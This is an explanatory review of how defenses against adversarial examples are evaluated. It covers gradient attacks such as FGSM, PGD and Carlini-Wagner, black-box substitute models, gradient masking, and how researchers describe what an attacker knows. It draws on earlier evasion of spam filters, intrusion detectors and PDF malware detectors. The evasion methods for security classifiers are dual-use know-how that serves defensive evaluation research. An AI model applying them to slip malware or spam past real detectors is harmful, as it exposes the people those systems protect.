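# Oblivious and Adaptive Attackers, Gradient Masking, and How Defenses Against Adversarial Examples Are Tested

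## Background: adversarial examples, gradient attacks and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Most of the research concerns images. An attacker takes a photograph that a model labels correctly and makes pixel changes too faint for a person to notice, and the model then gives it a wrong label, often one the attacker chose. Researchers have proposed many defenses since 2013, and other researchers soon broke most of them. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) attributed many of these failures to the difficulty of testing defenses. Designers usually test a defense by attacking it themselves, and when their attacks fail, they can easily mistake that for robustness.

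### Classifiers, gradients and budgets

An image classifier takes in a list x of pixel brightness values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It computes one score for each class, and these scores are called the logits, written Z(x). A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier predicts the most probable class. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower a loss L, which is large when the correct class has a low probability. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability.

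Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. This gradient has one entry per pixel value and points in the direction that increases the loss fastest.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs so slightly that the change was hard to see, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labeled every altered picture in their display an ostrich. Random noise is far less effective. On MNIST, a standard set of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, their perturbations had a standard deviation of about 0.06 and reduced accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but only reduced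 accuracy to 51%. Few of the possible small changes to an image produce an adversarial example, so an attacker has to search for one that does.

The usual definition counts x′ as an adversarial example for x if the model misclassifies x′ and its distance from x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Most papers use one of two distances. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, so an L2 budget allows a few large changes or many tiny ones.

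The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Carlini and colleagues conceded that real attackers need not keep to an L2 or L∞ budget. They defended such limits because a claim that specifies one is precise enough to refute, and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. *Position* (2025), an essay mainly about attacks on language models, calls robustness to small perturbations a "toy" problem on which progress has nonetheless been slow and often hindered by lax evaluations.

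### Three gradient attacks

The cheapest search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed. It takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here y is the correct label. Every pixel value moves by ε, upward where that raises the loss and downward where it does not.

For example, suppose a linear classifier has four inputs and two classes, A and B. It computes z = w·x, the difference between the two logits, with weights w = (2, −1, 3, −2), and answers A when z is positive. It correctly classifies the input x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5) as A, because z = 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.9 − 1.0 = 0.5, which gives A a probability of about 62%. Raising z lowers the loss, so the gradient of the loss with respect to x points in the opposite direction to w. It is about −0.38 · w, or (−0.76, 0.38, −1.13, 0.76).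 FGSM keeps only the signs, (−1, +1, −1, +1), multiplies them by ε, and adds the result to x. With ε = 0.1, the new input is (0.4, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6). Its score is 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.3, so the classifier answers B.

The score fell by 0.8, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. No other change within the L∞ budget lowers it further, so FGSM finds the exact worst case for a linear classifier. Choosing the signs at random usually fails even with only four inputs, because only two of the sixteen ways to move each input up or down by 0.1 flip the label. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the score can shift by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight, so more inputs help the attacker. If the average weight stays at 2 but the classifier has 784 inputs, as many as an MNIST image has pixels, a change of 0.001 per pixel can shift the score by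 about 1.57, three times the margin in the example. In their test, a linear classifier distinguishing 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25.

Because neural networks are not linear, a single gradient step is only an approximation. Many networks are piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the FGSM direction crosses more of the linear pieces than a random direction does. The slope may change little from one piece to the next. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the target class's logit changes almost linearly between an image and its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. Even so, the gradient at the starting image can be a poor guide to how the network behaves a full ε away.

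Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any pixel value outside the budget back to its edge. Attackers usually run PGD several times from random starting points inside the budget and keep the best result.

An attack that takes many steps can succeed far more often than one that takes a single step. Carlini and Wagner attacked undefended networks, trying to make them output a randomly chosen wrong label, with no cap on ε. FGSM succeeded on 42% of MNIST digits, 51% of images from CIFAR-10 (small color pictures in ten classes) and 2% of images from ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). An iterated version of FGSM, close to PGD, succeeded on 100%, 100% and 99%. Testing the ImageNet network with targeted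 FGSM alone would therefore have made it look nearly immune.

The evidence that PGD is reliable is experimental. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they allowed that isolated inputs with higher loss might exist.

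PGD fixes the budget and maximizes the loss inside it. Minimum-norm attacks instead look for the smallest change that produces the error. For the four-input classifier, the nearest point on the boundary between A and B lies at an L2 distance of 0.12, while the FGSM step covered 0.2. In a neural network no formula gives that nearest point, and Carlini and Wagner search for it by gradient descent on a sum of two terms:

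minimize ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′)

ℓ(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term is the squared L2 distance from the original image. The second is a loss on the logits, where t is the target class. The difference inside it is positive while another class has a higher logit than t and negative once t has the highest. The constant κ sets how far t must lead. At κ = 0 a bare lead is enough, and a larger κ yields an adversarial example that the model misclassifies with high confidence. The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the search stays too close to the original image to change the label, and if c is too large, the result is farther away than necessary. The attacker therefore uses binary search to find the smallest c that works. On ImageNet, an L∞ version of the attack could force any chosen label by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value.

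Using logits is essential because a confident network's probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that they barely respond to small changes in the input. For a loss computed from probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about a millionth at the original image and about a half at the nearest adversarial example. No single value of c can balance the two terms over such a range.

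### Access, substitute models and transfer

All three attacks need the input gradient, and computing it directly requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker can read the model's parameters. With black-box access, the attacker can see at most the model's outputs, which may be probabilities or only the label. These terms describe access to the model. Whether the attacker also knows that a defense is in place is a separate matter, though usage varies. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines white-box attacks as those made with full knowledge of the system, and includes adaptive attacks, which use knowledge of the defense.

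Limiting an attacker to black-box access gives a model only partial protection, because adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, a property called transferability. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for each of six differently built or trained models and fed them to the other five. The error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of models. These digits had the smallest perturbations that would fool the original model. Examples that the original model misclassifies with high confidence, such as those produced with a large κ, are more likely to transfer.

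An attacker can exploit this by training a substitute model that imitates the target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) began with a handful of images, queried the target for their labels and trained a substitute on the results. They then shifted each image in the direction that most changed the substitute's output, queried the target again, and repeated the cycle. This concentrated the queries where they were most informative about the boundaries between classes. Finally, they ran an ordinary white-box attack on the substitute, without access to the target's gradients. A network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84% of the resulting images, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96% and 89%. According to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), 800 queries were enough for the Amazon and Google models.

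### What a failed attack can establish

Defenses either try to give an altered image its correct label or try to detect and reject it. The main example of the first kind is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. Against a detector, an attacker has to obtain a wrong label and also avoid detection. A detector could stop every attack by rejecting every input, but it would be useless, so false alarms matter as much as correct detections. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested two early detectors on CIFAR-10 and found that catching 70% of adversarial images meant rejecting 40% of legitimate ones.

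For defenses that classify inputs, the standard measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. The aim is to know the share for which *no* change within the budget causes an error. An attack tries only some of the possible changes, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on that share. The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks, so at most 46% of the test images were safe. Even many failed attacks cannot prove that an input is safe, because a single untried change within the budget could still cause an error. A mathematical proof can give a lower bound, but Carlini and colleagues judged in 2019 that the available methods often took too much computation even for modest networks, unless the designers had built the network to make proof easier.

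An attack can fail for trivial reasons even when the network is vulnerable. In their 2016 experiments, Carlini and Wagner ran the same search on the same undefended MNIST network with two versions of one loss. The attack reached even the hardest target class for every image when they computed the loss from logits, but only 18% to 53% of the time when they computed it from probabilities, depending on how they kept pixel values in the valid range. Such mistakes still occur. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) scored attack implementations by how close they came to the best result from any tested attack. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another.

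Testers can reduce this risk by running several different attacks and counting an input as robust only if every attack fails on it. The most popular collection of attacks is AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as the current standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark. AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD, the minimum-norm attack FAB, and the Square Attack, which needs no gradient (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026). However, it runs the same attacks on every model and could not have been designed for defenses developed after it.

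An attack can fail against a model that isn't robust, either because the attacker didn't know about the defense or because the search for adversarial examples failed for some other reason. Carlini and Wagner reimplemented a detector that caught 98.5% of adversarial digits made for the undefended network. When they aimed the same attack at the defended network, it succeeded every time, with perturbations about 10% larger. Even when the attacker knows about the defense, the search may fail because the attacker chose a poor loss, as in the MNIST experiment. It may also fail because the defense deprives the attacker of a useful gradient without removing the model's errors, which researchers call gradient masking.

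## What attackers were assumed to know before deep learning

Computer security researchers were testing detectors against evasion more than ten years before altered photographs drew attention to the same problem in deep networks. Spammers and intruders benefit from evading a detector and can study it, so for every test researchers had to assume how much the attacker knew. Their assumptions ranged from full knowledge of the detector to little more than the ability to send it messages.

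### Mimicry attacks on intrusion detectors

An intrusion detection system watches a computer for signs of a break-in. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied detectors that learn how a program normally behaves and raise an alarm when it behaves differently. These detectors monitor system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. During a learning phase, the detector stores every run of six consecutive calls the program makes in a database. Later, it counts how many of the program's runs of six are not in that database.

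Designers often tested such detectors on attacks that were already popular, whose writers may not have had the detector in mind. Wagner and Soto assumed a better-informed attacker, who knows the detection algorithm because the source code of a widely used detector will leak. The attacker also knows most or all of the database, because a program behaves much the same on any two machines with the same operating system and configuration. Finally, the attacker can take control of the program without triggering an alarm, because many break-ins involve no system call until the attacker starts to do damage.

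This attacker can simulate the detector offline and look for a sequence of system calls that does the damage but passes as normal. Wagner and Soto named this a mimicry attack. One exists exactly when the set A of sequences that the detector accepts overlaps the set M of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. M is very large because the attacker can pad the harmful calls with harmless ones. Almost any system call can serve as padding, since an invalid argument makes it fail harmlessly and the detectors of the time ignored whether calls succeeded. Whether a call raises an alarm depends only on that call and the five before it, so a computer can search for an overlap in less than a second.

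They tried this on a detector called pH, using a published attack on a file server. The original attack needed three calls that could not appear in any sequence the detector accepted, so padding alone could not hide it. They rewrote the attack to add an administrator account to the password file instead of opening a command shell. Their program then found a sequence of more than 130 calls, only eight of which belonged to the attack, that contained no unfamiliar run of six calls. They checked this sequence against the database but never ran it on a protected machine, and they did not measure how well an attacker could predict another machine's database. The attack therefore showed how useful such knowledge would be, but not how easily an attacker could get it. They recommended that every paper proposing a new detector include a detailed analysis of how it could be evaded.

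### Spammers with full knowledge and spammers with queries

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Their filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which gives each word a weight according to how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. They assumed the spammer knew all the weights, the threshold and how harmful each kind of error was to the filter's owner, and could therefore compute the easiest set of changes that would bring the total below the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that neither side would know all this in practice, but thought each could make a rough guess.

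They tested the filter on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. At the setting with the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, it missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each. They then built a filter that takes the spammer's strategy into account. If A(x) is the message that the spammer would make out of x, the new filter estimates the probability of seeing message x′ as spam by

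P′(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over all x for which A(x) = x′

The filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into x′. It missed only 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail.

The figure of 93 depends on Dalvi and colleagues' explicit assumption that the spammer believes the filter takes no account of attacks. The spammer chose all the added words to defeat the old filter, with perfect knowledge of that model and no knowledge of the defense, so the test measured the new filter against an oblivious attack. In a further experiment, the spammer adapted somewhat, training a new naive Bayes model on the defended filter's decisions in each round and attacking that model. The defended filter still did better than naive Bayes in every round, but the spammer was still treating it as a naive Bayes filter. Dalvi and colleagues left the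 best attack on the defended filter to future work.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that attackers rarely have perfect knowledge of a classifier and have to learn about it by experiment. Their spammer has one spam message, one legitimate message and a test account behind the filter to see which messages it blocks. The theory assumes that the spammer also knows the filter's features, the message properties it uses. In the experiment, the filters used almost 290,000 features, but the spammer had only a list of English words, either 23,000 from a dictionary or a selection of 1,000.

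The spammer starts from the legitimate message, which gets through, and treats it as the spam message plus a list of changes. The attack tries undoing one change at a time or replacing two changes with a different one, and keeps the result if the filter still lets it through. Each success brings the message closer to the original spam. Lowd and Meek proved that, if the filter is linear and every change costs the same, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes needed to get through.

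The attack did better in practice. With the dictionary list, the median attack changed 23 words against a naive Bayes filter and 10 against another common type of linear filter. In each configuration the median was within 17% of the minimum, and the worst result was 50% above it. These figures exclude the 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against the other filter in which the attack could not start, because swapping words between the two message bodies did not change the filter's decision. The median number of queries was 261,000 for the dictionary list against naive Bayes and 9,000 in the configuration that needed the fewest. A spammer therefore doesn't need to know the filter's weights, but must be able to send thousands of test messages without anyone noticing.

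### Five items of knowledge

According to Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, earlier work had discussed the attacker's knowledge only qualitatively, mostly depending on the application. They proposed to state it separately for each of five items:

1. the training data;
2. the feature set;
3. the learning algorithm and the kind of decision function, for example a linear one;
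4. the trained parameters, such as the weights of a linear classifier;
5. feedback from the classifier, such as its labels for inputs that the attacker submits.

The three earlier attackers differ on nearly every item.

| | Wagner and Soto | Dalvi and colleagues | Lowd and Meek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Not needed | Not needed | One spam and one legitimate message |
| Feature set | Known | Known | A list of likely words |
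| Learning algorithm | Known | Known for the undefended filter | Only that the filter is linear |
| Trained parameters | Most or all of the database | Known for the undefended filter | Unknown |
| Feedback | Not needed | Not needed in the first round | Blocked or not, for any test message |

Biggio, Fumera and Roli wanted this list for a particular kind of testing. In what they call a reactive arms race, the designer waits for an attack, studies it and updates the classifier. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a spammer who writes "che4p" for "cheap" until the filter learns that spelling too. Attacks collected this way targeted the previous version of the filter, so catching them is weak evidence that the filter will catch attacks aimed at its current version.

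In a proactive arms race, the designer plays the attacker before releasing the classifier. The designer specifies the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the five items, and which inputs the attacker can change, then derives the best attack under those assumptions. If the attack does too much damage, the designer changes the classifier and repeats the process. Biggio, Fumera and Roli call this a what-if analysis, in which changing any of the five items gives a different scenario. They expected it to slow each round of the arms race, since attackers would need more time and skill to find a weakness, but not to end it.

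### The gradient attack of 2013

By 2013 some researchers believed that nonlinear classifiers were hard to evade. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes how Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files in 2013. The detector was a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. A linear SVM has a flat boundary, but theirs used an RBF kernel, which compares a file with stored training examples and allows a curved boundary. Their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files, and Šrndić and Laskov attributed this to the nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli argue that the attack was suited to linear classifiers, and that resistance to an attack designed for a different kind of classifier is not useful evidence of resistance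 to stronger attacks.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, developed an attack that does suit nonlinear classifiers. It works on any classifier that computes a differentiable score g(x), where a high score means malicious and a low one legitimate. They defined two levels of knowledge, both of which concern the model, since the classifiers had no added defense:

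- An attacker with *perfect knowledge* knows the feature set, the type of classifier and the trained model, and can therefore compute g exactly.
- An attacker with *limited knowledge* knows the feature set and the type of classifier, but neither the trained model nor its training data. This attacker collects similar data, labels them by querying the target where possible, and trains a substitute model with its own score ĝ.

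Starting from a malicious sample x⁰, the attacker solves

minimize ĝ(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures the amount of change and d_max is the budget. With perfect knowledge, g takes the place of ĝ. The attacker pushes the score as low as the budget permits, because a designer could catch samples that only just cross the boundary by moving the threshold slightly. The search works much like projected gradient descent and stops when a step brings almost no improvement. Biggio and Roli describe the later use of that method on deep networks as an independent rediscovery.

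Descent on the score alone has a weakness. Training gives a classifier little reason to behave sensibly in regions with no training examples, so the search can wander into such a region and get stuck there. A substitute model is also least reliable in these regions. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term, which they called the mimicry component:

minimize ĝ(x) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

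The sum runs over n legitimate samples xᵢ. The function k is largest when x coincides with xᵢ and falls off with distance, at a rate that h controls. The constant λ sets the strength of the term, which pulls the malicious sample toward known legitimate ones. This makes the route less direct, so the attacker may need more changes to reach the same score.

### Testing the attack on PDF malware

The main test used 500 malicious PDF files from a public collection and 500 harmless ones from the web. Biggio and colleagues randomly split them into 500 for training and 500 for testing, and did this five times. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure. Removing an object from a PDF can corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only increase the counts, by at most 50 keywords in all. The attacker with limited knowledge had 100 samples labeled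 by the target classifier. For every classifier, the researchers set the threshold to flag 0.5% of harmless files, then measured how many malicious files it missed as the attacker added more keywords.

Without the mimicry term, 5 to 10 added keywords were enough to evade the linear SVM almost every time. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack raised the count of one keyword to the maximum allowed before moving on to the next. The keyword was usually /Linearized, which is typical of legitimate files. Evading SVMs with an RBF kernel took somewhat more added keywords. Attackers with limited knowledge succeeded only slightly less often than those with perfect knowledge. That result probably overstates how well they would do in practice, because their 100 samples came from the same collection as the target's training data.

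The neural networks seemed much more robust than either kind of SVM. These were small networks with one hidden layer, and their output g runs from 0 for legitimate to 1 for malicious. The gradient formula explains the result:

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖᵢ

Here δₖ is the output of hidden neuron k, also between 0 and 1, vₖᵢ is the weight from input i to that neuron, and wₖ is the weight from the neuron to the output. The factor g(1 − g) is 0.25 when the network is undecided, at g = 0.5, but about 0.001 when it is confident that a file is malicious, at g = 0.999. This makes the whole gradient 250 times smaller. The factors δₖ(1 − δₖ) shrink in the same way when a hidden neuron's output is close to 0 or 1. The score is therefore almost flat far from the boundary. For most of the malicious files, the search stopped after a few steps, and for many it could not start.

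Where the gradient of g was close to zero and plain descent stalled, the mimicry term pulled the search toward legitimate files, so it could cross the flat region to a place where g began to fall. Biggio and colleagues set λ to 500 and h to 10 and used at most 50 legitimate samples, so that λ/(nh) was about 1, comparable to the full range of g. With the term added, the networks missed far more malicious files, whether the attacker had perfect or limited knowledge. Plain descent had therefore failed to find evasive files that were within the budget. Against the linear SVM, the same term made the attack less successful, because plain descent was already taking the best route.

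A designer who had run only plain gradient descent would have chosen the neural network as the safest of the three classifiers. The attacker in the PDF test had perfect knowledge and could compute g exactly, but the attack failed until it included a term that worked where g was flat. Researchers later named this effect gradient masking. Here it arose by accident, since nobody had designed the network to resist attack. Carlini and Wagner ran into a similar problem in 2016 when they computed their loss from probabilities.

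### Attacking a deployed detector

Biggio and colleagues changed keyword counts rather than files, and their attackers had well-matched data. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) attacked a real online service, PDFrate, which scored uploaded PDF files for maliciousness from 0% to 100%. PDFrate computed 202 features of each file and classified it with a random forest, a vote among 1,000 decision trees. Its designers had described 135 of the features, and the attackers could set 35 freely and increase another 33. They changed these features by inserting text in a part of the file that PDFrate scanned but PDF readers skip, so the malicious code still worked.

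They described the attacker's knowledge with three letters, F for the features, T for the training data and C for the classification algorithm. Each letter means that the attacker has substantial, but not complete, knowledge of that component. They tested only the four of the eight combinations that include F, because they knew of no good method for an attacker who does not know the features. An attacker who did not know the training data used a surrogate collection from other sources, and one who did not know the algorithm trained an SVM in place of the random forest.

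Šrndić and Laskov used two attacks on 100 malicious files, nearly all of which had originally scored 100%. One attack copied as many feature values as possible from a harmless file. It tried 30 harmless files for each malicious one and submitted the version that did best against a local classifier. The other was the gradient attack with the mimicry term. A random forest has no gradient, so they ran this attack on the substitute SVM and submitted the results to PDFrate.

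The gradient attack lowered the median score to about 34% with knowledge of the features alone. The best attack with all three kinds of knowledge lowered it to 28%, only six points further. The small difference is surprising because the substitute SVM in the first attack classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly. Knowing the training data also let the attacker predict the outcome. A local random forest trained on the original data gave the altered files a median score of 29%, almost the same as PDFrate's 28%. A local forest trained on surrogate data gave 18%, while PDFrate gave 37%. An attacker who relied on the surrogate would have been too optimistic but would still have had considerable success.

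They also tested a defense that PDFrate's designers had proposed. The designers anticipated an attacker who would replace the most important feature values with random values typical of harmless files, so they added malicious samples altered in this way to the training data. The defense worked against that attack, but detection accuracy fell below 10% against Šrndić and Laskov's copying attack. Retraining on samples from the copying attack restored resistance to it. PDFrate's designers had been proactive in Biggio, Fumera and Roli's sense because they simulated an attack in advance, but they simulated only one, and an attacker could use another.

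### A compact notation

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli condensed the attacker's knowledge into one expression:

θ = (D, X, f, w)

D is the training data, X the feature set, f the learning algorithm and the objective it minimizes, and w the trained parameters. A hat marks a component the attacker has to estimate or replace. Feedback no longer has its own entry, but comes in when the attacker uses the target's answers to label substitute data.

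Take the attacker with limited knowledge who faced the linear SVM in the PDF test. This attacker knew that the features were keyword counts and that the target was a linear SVM, so X and f have no hats. In place of the 500 training files the attacker had 100 others, which gives D̂, and training an SVM on these produced estimated weights, ŵ. The attacker's knowledge was therefore

θ = (D̂, X, f, ŵ)

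A hat marks a component the attacker has to guess, so an attacker with perfect knowledge has no hats. If the attacker also has to guess the type of classifier, f̂ replaces f. Biggio and Roli call the case where all four components have hats "zero-knowledge".

All four symbols describe a classifier and none stands for a defense, so the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' paper is hard to classify. The spammer knew the features, algorithm and weights of the original filter exactly, but did not know that it had been replaced by a filter that anticipated the attack. X, f and w have no hats if θ describes the original filter, but f and w both need hats if θ describes the filter in use.

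## Zero, limited and perfect knowledge of the defense

A list of what the attacker knows about a classifier does not settle whether the attacker knows that someone has added a defense to it. In 2017 several groups working on deep networks began to treat this as a question of its own. Carlini and Wagner organized their study of ten detectors around it. They write F for the unprotected classifier and D for the detector that its owner has added, and they define three attackers:

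- A *zero-knowledge* attacker makes adversarial examples for F and does not know that D exists.
- A *perfect-knowledge* attacker knows what kind of detector protects F, knows all its parameters, and tries to fool F and D at once.
- A *limited-knowledge* attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how its designers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

All three definitions describe what the attacker knows about the detector. The zero-knowledge attacker may still know every parameter of the classifier F, and in the experiments this attacker ran a full white-box attack on F.

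### Two meanings of "zero-knowledge"

Carlini and Wagner credit this division to the 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues, although that paper's two levels, perfect and limited knowledge, both describe what the attacker knows about the classifier. The first version of Carlini and Wagner's paper, from May 2017, describes the same three attackers but calls them oblivious, white-box and black-box, and credits nobody for the division.

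Biggio and Roli use "zero-knowledge" for the case where all four components of θ have hats, and treat the term as a synonym for black-box access. They point out that even this attacker knows something. For example, someone who wants to evade a malware detector has to know whether it examines a program's code or watches the program run, because adding code that never executes has no effect on a detector that watches the program run.

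The same word can therefore describe nearly opposite attackers. One may have a complete copy of the classifier but not know that the defense exists, while the other has to guess almost everything about the classifier, and the definition doesn't specify whether there is a defense. "Gray-box" causes similar confusion. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) uses it for an attacker who has the model's architecture and parameters but is unaware of the defense, while Biggio and Roli use it for an attacker with limited knowledge of the classifier.

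### Static, oblivious and adaptive attackers

Other papers used different terms for the same distinction. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, February 2017) described a static adversary, who has access to the classifier but not to the detector, and a dynamic adversary, who has access to both and to their gradients. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) kept "static" for an attacker who is unaware of any defense, and called an attacker who knows the defense and adjusts to it "adaptive". Both of its attackers have white-box access to the model, so they differ only in what they know about the defense.

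A static attacker is thus the same as an oblivious one. (In the theory of online algorithms, by contrast, an oblivious adversary knows the algorithm but not the outcomes of its random choices.) "Adaptive" became the usual word for the informed attacker, and since 2018 the standard meaning of "adaptive attack" has been an attack designed after the defense is final, using knowledge of how the defense works.

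The table sorts these names by the two kinds of knowledge.

| | Unaware of the defense | Knows the kind of defense, but not its parameters | Knows the defense completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Has the classifier's parameters** (Biggio and Roli: perfect knowledge) | Zero-knowledge or oblivious (Carlini and Wagner); static (Metzen and colleagues, He and colleagues); gray-box (Guo and colleagues) | Limited-knowledge, if the detector is a separate model (Carlini and Wagner) | Perfect-knowledge (Carlini and Wagner); dynamic (Metzen and colleagues); adaptive (He and colleagues) |
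| **Has to estimate them** (Biggio and Roli: limited or zero knowledge) | Black-box (Guo and colleagues) | Limited-knowledge, if one network both classifies and detects (Carlini and Wagner) | No common name |

"Adaptive" can also describe an attacker who adapts to a system's answers, which is possible without knowing which defense is in place. Lowd and Meek's spammer chose each test message based on how the filter had handled the previous ones. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023), which deals with attacks on systems that reveal only their decisions, therefore calls an attack "adapted" if its designers knew the defense, and separates this from tuning an attack while it runs. For example, a defense might look for queries that resemble one another. An attacker who knows this can add a step that transforms each query without affecting the model's answer, then use the system's answers to work out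 how best to set that step. *The Adaptive Arms Race* argues that an accurate test of a black-box system needs both adapting the attack to the defense and tuning it as it runs.

### The order of the three tests

Carlini and Wagner first tested each detector against the zero-knowledge attacker. They made adversarial examples for the classifier F with a strong attack and checked whether the detector D caught them. Any detector should pass, since the attacker is not trying to avoid it. A detector that fails will also fail against better-informed attackers, who can run the same attack.

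Carlini and Wagner next tried the perfect-knowledge attack, which needs a loss that is low only when F gives the wrong label and D accepts the image. They call finding such a loss the most difficult step. If this attack fails, the limited-knowledge attacker, who knows less, should fail too. The limited-knowledge test is therefore interesting only when the zero-knowledge attack has failed and the perfect-knowledge attack has succeeded. It then shows how much protection the owner gains by keeping the detector's parameters secret.

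These inferences are not equally safe. A better-informed attacker can certainly repeat an attack that succeeds, but a failed perfect-knowledge attack shows only that one particular attack failed, and a better loss might have worked. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) argues that an adaptive attack should almost always do substantially better than an oblivious one, so similar results are a warning that the adaptive attack is badly suited to the defense. It describes a defense whose designers had reported similar results for the two kinds of attack on an adversarially trained model. According to one of their two descriptions, their adaptive attack used PGD to make several adversarial examples from the same image and then averaged them. If PGD is ineffective against the defense, averaging its results is unlikely to help much. The same work treats results against oblivious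 attackers as useful only as a sanity check and advises against presenting them in the main part of a paper.

### Ten detectors and two datasets

By early 2017, many attempts to classify adversarial images correctly had failed, and researchers had turned to detecting them instead. Carlini and Wagner examined the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on detection. Each detector relied on a difference between adversarial and natural images, and Carlini and Wagner wanted to know which of these differences were intrinsic to adversarial examples and which were by-products of the attacks then in use.

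They tested on MNIST, where their undefended network had 99.4% accuracy, and on CIFAR-10, where it had 91.5%. They left out ImageNet because, according to the first version of the paper, it is harder to defend. To fool a network, CIFAR-10 images need changes three times as large as ImageNet images do, and MNIST digits ten times as large. A detector that failed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 was therefore unlikely to work on ImageNet.

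They used their own minimum-norm L2 attack, with a target class for each image. The attack has no fixed limit on distortion, so a high success rate alone does not show that a defense is useless. The attacker may have had to change the images a great deal. So they also reported the mean distortion, which is the average L2 distance between an image and its adversarial version. On the undefended MNIST network, it was 2.05. A useful defense would either make the attack fail or increase the distortion until people could see it.

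Carlini and Wagner found no public code for seven of the ten detectors, even after contacting the designers, so they had to rebuild those seven. A poor reconstruction could make a detector look weaker than it was. To reduce this risk, they confirmed that several of their versions caught the weaker attacks about as well as the designers had reported.

### An extra class for adversarial images

Kathrin Grosse and colleagues proposed a classifier with one more class than the data has. For MNIST the procedure is:

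1. Train an ordinary network, F_base, on the ten digits.
2. Use F_base to make an adversarial version of every training image.
3. Label all these versions as an eleventh class.
4. Train a new network, F_secured, on the original and adversarial images together.

The resulting detector caught nearly 100% of adversarial examples made with FGSM or with JSMA, an older attack that changes one pixel at a time. Carlini and Wagner then trained it on examples from their own stronger attack. This produced the detector mentioned earlier, which caught 98.5% of new adversarial digits made for F_base. It classified about half of the rest correctly, so fewer than one in a hundred adversarial images caused an unnoticed error.

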